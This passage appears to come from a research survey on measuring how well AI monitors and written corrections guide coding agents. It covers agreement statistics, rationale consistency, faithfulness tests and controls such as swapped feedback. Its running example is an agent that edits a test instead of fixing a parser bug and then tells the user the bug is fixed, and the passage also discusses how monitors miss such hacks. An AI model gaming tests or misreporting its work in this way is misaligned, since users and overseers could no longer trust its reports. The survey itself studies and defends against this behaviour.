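κ = (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.84. With the same proportions in only 30 corrections, it would run from 0.44 to 0.96. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert on only 30 documents. Kappa was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, but the paper did not consider the scores reliable because the sample was so small.

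Percentage agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), two doctoral students judged 300 program inputs. Using five labels, they agreed on 91.7 per cent, with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.82. Merging the labels into "valid" and "other" raised agreement to 97.7 per cent, but kappa barely changed. Both students judged nearly all the inputs invalid, so with two labels they would have agreed on about 87 per cent by chance.

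Agreement also depends on what the assessors are asked. In *Help Me Write a Story*, three people assessed each of 1,920 pieces of feedback that models had written on short stories. The researchers had damaged many of the stories by translating them back and forth, swapping two sentences or deleting one. The table gives GPT-4's average scores, from 0 to 1, and the assessors' agreement across all eight models. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but works for more than two people.

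| Question | GPT-4's score | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feedback specific to this story? | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Would following it improve the story? | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Would it fix the biggest problem? | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Would it repair the deliberate damage? | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Feedback can be specific and mostly correct but miss what matters most. Across all the models, feedback scored 0.44 on finding the biggest problem in a story when the prompt asked for a single sentence about the one problem, and 0.72 when it asked for a list covering set categories. A list has more chances to include the right point, so the task is harder for a monitor that writes one short correction.

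### Whether readers can predict the agent

Barez and colleagues define explanation utility as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

Suppose readers see the coding agent's attempts and scores, then choose which of several changes it will make next. Those who also see the correction are right in 78 of 100 trials, and those who don't are right in 60. The gain is 18 percentage points, with a standard error of

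√(0.78 × 0.22/100 + 0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.064.

The 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true gain could plausibly be from 5 to 31 points. The margin is wider if a few readers make all the predictions, because one person's answers are not independent. Since both groups see the score, the gain measures what the words add to the score. In a variant from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), readers make predictions before and after they see the explanations, which reduces the effect of differences in readers' skill.

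*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a written explanation can also leak the answer. A reader who sees "restore it and fix the parser" can copy the prediction from the correction, so the gain in accuracy shows little more than that the agent follows instructions. It is harder to predict what the agent will do after training, when it sees no correction, the specification has changed and a test really is out of date. A reader who can predict this knows something about what the agent learned.

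Models can stand in for human readers, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can predict the answer without using the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the reader and found that more fluent rewriting did not necessarily improve its predictions, which is direct evidence that a more readable explanation isn't always more useful for prediction. Biddulph and Carroll's monitor recall is a related but narrower test, since it measures whether a reader finds a hack stated in the text.

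### Whether readers can act on it

Debugging utility has the same form:

P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation).

The reader of the feedback can also be a model. In Zhang and colleagues' test of persistent failures, step-by-step critiques scored 48 points higher on utility than the word "incorrect" alone.

Researchers have run tests of this kind on people for years. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes studies in which users looked for a planted bug, some with only the model's predictions and others also with explanations. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), a study of 45 people, automatically generated explanations clearly helped participants identify what had gone wrong, but the evidence that they helped participants choose a solution was weaker (p = 0.06).

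How long a repair takes also matters. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) scored directions by whether a simulated reader reached its goal and how far it had to travel. People tended to rate directions higher when the simulated reader did better, and brevity alone did not explain their ratings.

Ratings are still a poor substitute for testing what readers can do. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reviews trials of model-written feedback for students. In one trial, students rated the feedback 1.19 standard deviations more useful than a general instruction to revise. In another, almost all the benefits disappeared once students no longer had the feedback. Developers face the same risk with agents, which may do well only while a correction is in their context.

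*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures the value of an explanation by how much it improves a decision. In its auditing example, the auditor scores 1 for identifying what caused an unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise. For the invented log, an auditor would score 1 for tracing the habit of inserting today's date to the entries that caused it.

### Comparing a monitor's reasons with a person's

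A monitor can reach the right verdict while missing everything an expert would have noticed. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a measure of this called Rationale Consistency and a procedure for calculating it called MetaJudge. This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues whose judges learned to repeat their critiques.

The procedure has five steps:

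1. Collect pairs of responses for which a human expert has chosen the better one and written down the reasons. Wang and colleagues sampled 250 examples from each of four areas of HelpSteer3, a collection of expert preferences.
2. Split the expert's reasons into separate, concrete points and drop generic remarks. GPT-5 did this, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven points.
3. Have the judge list five reasons, most important first, and then choose a response.
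4. Have another model score how well each of the judge's reasons matches each human point, from 0 to 1. A reason that is too vague to locate the fault scores 0.
5. Pair reasons with points, using each at most once, so that the total score is as high as possible.

Rationale Consistency is the average, over all examples, of

total score of the best pairing / number of human points.

The same calculation works for a correction. Suppose an expert makes three points about the date-parser attempt: the agent changed the expected date, left the month error in the parser, and told the user that the bug was fixed. The monitor's first reason, "It changed the test instead of the parser", scores 1 against the first point and 0.5 against the second. Its second reason, "The parser still returns the wrong month", scores 1 against the second point. Its other three reasons concern style and match none of the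 points. The best pairing scores 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Each reason can be used only once, so the monitor can't earn credit for several points with one broad complaint.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4 on Rationale Consistency. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's Rationale Consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of under 100 characters for a product called Tips. The expert made four points, including that one response left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. Both models picked the other response. o3 made three of the expert's points, while o3-mini made none and instead praised the chosen response's emoji and its "Under 100 Characters" heading.

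Wang and colleagues conclude that models often rely on surface features where experts check the facts. The measure also lowers scores. Five reasons can match at most five of seven human points, or 71 per cent. A valid reason that the expert didn't mention gets no credit, and a second expert would probably miss some of the first expert's points too. A score under 40 per cent therefore doesn't mean that most of a judge's reasons are false.

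The scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching. Models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing examples that other people had annotated, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. Rationale Consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for listing the expert's points early. This raised consistency to 0.37, nearly eliminated one-sided praise, and raised the larger judge's average on two tests of judging from 80.3 to 84.6. But consistency on creative writing rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

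A judge model rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them. A judge can therefore learn to produce the reasons a person would give without basing its verdict on them.

### Why a readable reason may not be the real one

A rater scoring a correction for legibility sees its text but not what produced the verdict, so the rater cannot detect the kind of after-the-fact justification that Tapwal and colleagues looked for.

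Asking a model to rate the quality of the reasoning doesn't solve the problem. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) removed steps from 450 mathematical solutions that people had checked, then had three models rate how complete each solution was, from 0 to 4. The average rating was still around 3 when 70 per cent of the middle steps were missing.

Mittal and Arike also replaced one step in each solution with an illogical one. The models reported an error in 88 to 94 per cent of these solutions but identified the altered step in only 56 to 68 per cent. They also reported errors in 40 to 55 per cent of the unaltered solutions. A monitor with the same weakness could correctly reject an attempt but identify the wrong step as the error.

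Testing faithfulness requires changing the question or the reasoning and observing the effect. Sivakumaran and colleagues added a hint to the question and checked whether a model that changed its answer mentioned the hint. They also cut the reasoning short to see whether the answer was already settled, and inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed.

These measures can disagree. Training Qwen3-14B to mention hints raised the share of changed answers in which it credited the hint, from 66 to 78 per cent. But the other two tests suggested its answers depended less on its reasoning than before. A monitor trained to admit one known bias might likewise improve only on the test of whether it admits that bias.

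For the coding monitor, a developer could take attempts whose only fault is an unnecessary change to a test. If that change was the real reason for the verdict, restoring the test should reverse the verdict. Suppose restoring the test reverses the verdict in 70 of 100 cases, while renaming a variable reverses it in 10. The 60-point difference is evidence that the stated reason affects the verdict. The developer would still need to examine the 30 verdicts that didn't change when the test was restored.

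Keeping the monitor's intermediate notes helps check whether its feedback reflects its recorded decisions. *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (2026) traces a tutoring agent's comments to its decisions, then to the evidence it recorded, and finally to the student's work. The comments had an average similarity of 0.48 to the decisions behind them, compared with 0.24 for random pairings. This shows that the comments reflected the recorded decisions, but the recorded evidence may not have caused those decisions.

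### Testing whether the meaning matters

An agent may improve after receiving corrections because it got another attempt or a longer prompt, regardless of what the corrections said. Three controls help rule this out.

| Control | What the agent receives | Expected result if the meaning matters |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | A correction written for another attempt with the same score | Performance falls |
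| Paraphrase | The same message in another model's words | Performance stays about the same |
| Bare score | The score in place of the correction | The correction's extra benefit disappears |

Swapping feedback between attempts has produced some of the clearest evidence that its content matters. Chen and colleagues' model repaired far fewer programs when given comments meant for other programs, and Lee and colleagues' molecules scored lower with shuffled feedback. The swapped comments must concern different faults, because a comment such as "restore the test" applies to any attempt that edited a test. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a way to check for generic comments in reviews of scientific papers, by comparing a model's review of one paper with human reviews of another in the same field. The model's comments are generic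 if this overlap is almost as high as the overlap with human reviews of the same paper.

Liang and colleagues' results were less encouraging. Their models wrote software tests over three rounds, and the feedback listed which faulty programs each earlier test had caught. Placebo feedback kept the number of catches but assigned them at random. Compared with independent attempts, real feedback lowered one model's success at catching faults by 6.1 points and raised another's by 2.7. The placebo produced almost the same changes, −6.2 and +3.2 points.

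On another set of tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 and 0.3 points, but the larger gain disappeared when both conditions had the same number of usable tests. Most of the effect evidently came from the repeated rounds or the general sense of progress. The feedback consisted of identifiers, so the result may not apply to written corrections.

In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) ran a paraphrase control on translation. One model commented on a translation, another reworded the comment, and the translator revised the translation using the reworded comment. Even a close rewording lowered translation quality by 1.87 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the original comment.

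This could mean that wording matters, or that the rewrites lost some of the meaning. Of 84 rewrites checked from the wider experiment, 81 kept the main issue, but only 70 passed a strict test of whether they preserved the message. A paraphrase control therefore needs a check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. The paraphrasing model also needs testing for unwanted traits, since Gisler and colleagues found that paraphrases can pass on such traits.

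The same experiment comes close to testing the effect of feedback length. With the score, main issue and recommendation fixed, translations revised using comments with little supporting detail averaged 83.3, against 80.7 for those revised using fuller comments. The unrevised translations averaged 83.5, so the shorter comments mainly did less harm. *iFlip* (2026), which used feedback to help a model rewrite text so that a classifier would change its label, found that shorter feedback hurt results on a test of logical relations between sentences. The best amount of detail seems to depend on the task.

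The third control can use a verdict in words instead of a score, as Song and colleagues did when they compared bare verdicts with full critiques. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a similar control, a fixed message that the solution contains errors and needs to be redone. Liu and colleagues list score-only feedback among the baselines that their translation experiment still lacks.

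The swap and paraphrase tests above mostly measured what a model did while the feedback was in its context. No one appears to have run them on written corrections during training and then tested the agent without feedback, although this has been proposed. The nearest precedent is SAPD, which shuffled the steps of reference solutions during training. No one appears to have asked people to predict an agent's behaviour from the corrections it received, either.
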